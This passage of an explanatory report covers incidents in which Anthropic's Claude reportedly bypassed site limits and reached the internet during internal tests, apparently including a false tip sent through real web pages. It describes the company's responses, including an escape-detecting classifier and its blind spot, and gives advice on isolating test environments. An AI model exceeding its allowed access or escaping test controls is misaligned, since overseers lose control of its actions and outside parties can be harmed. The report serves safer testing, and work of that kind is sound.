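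Anthropic notified the agencies and said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. IANS describes a narrower measure that covers only some types of access.

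Cutting the connection is the more dependable of these changes because it works even if the model's training fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard the company had already introduced, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, though, because the testers had deliberately sent the model to real web pages.

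Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it from outside systems. In an earlier set of incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Before each run, a tester should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

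Most tests of web agents can use copies of websites, with invented accounts and payment cards that can't be charged. If a test needs a live site, the gate can let the agent read pages but block it from submitting forms. A tester who also wants the agent to submit forms should first get permission from the site's operator, who may be able to provide a test version.
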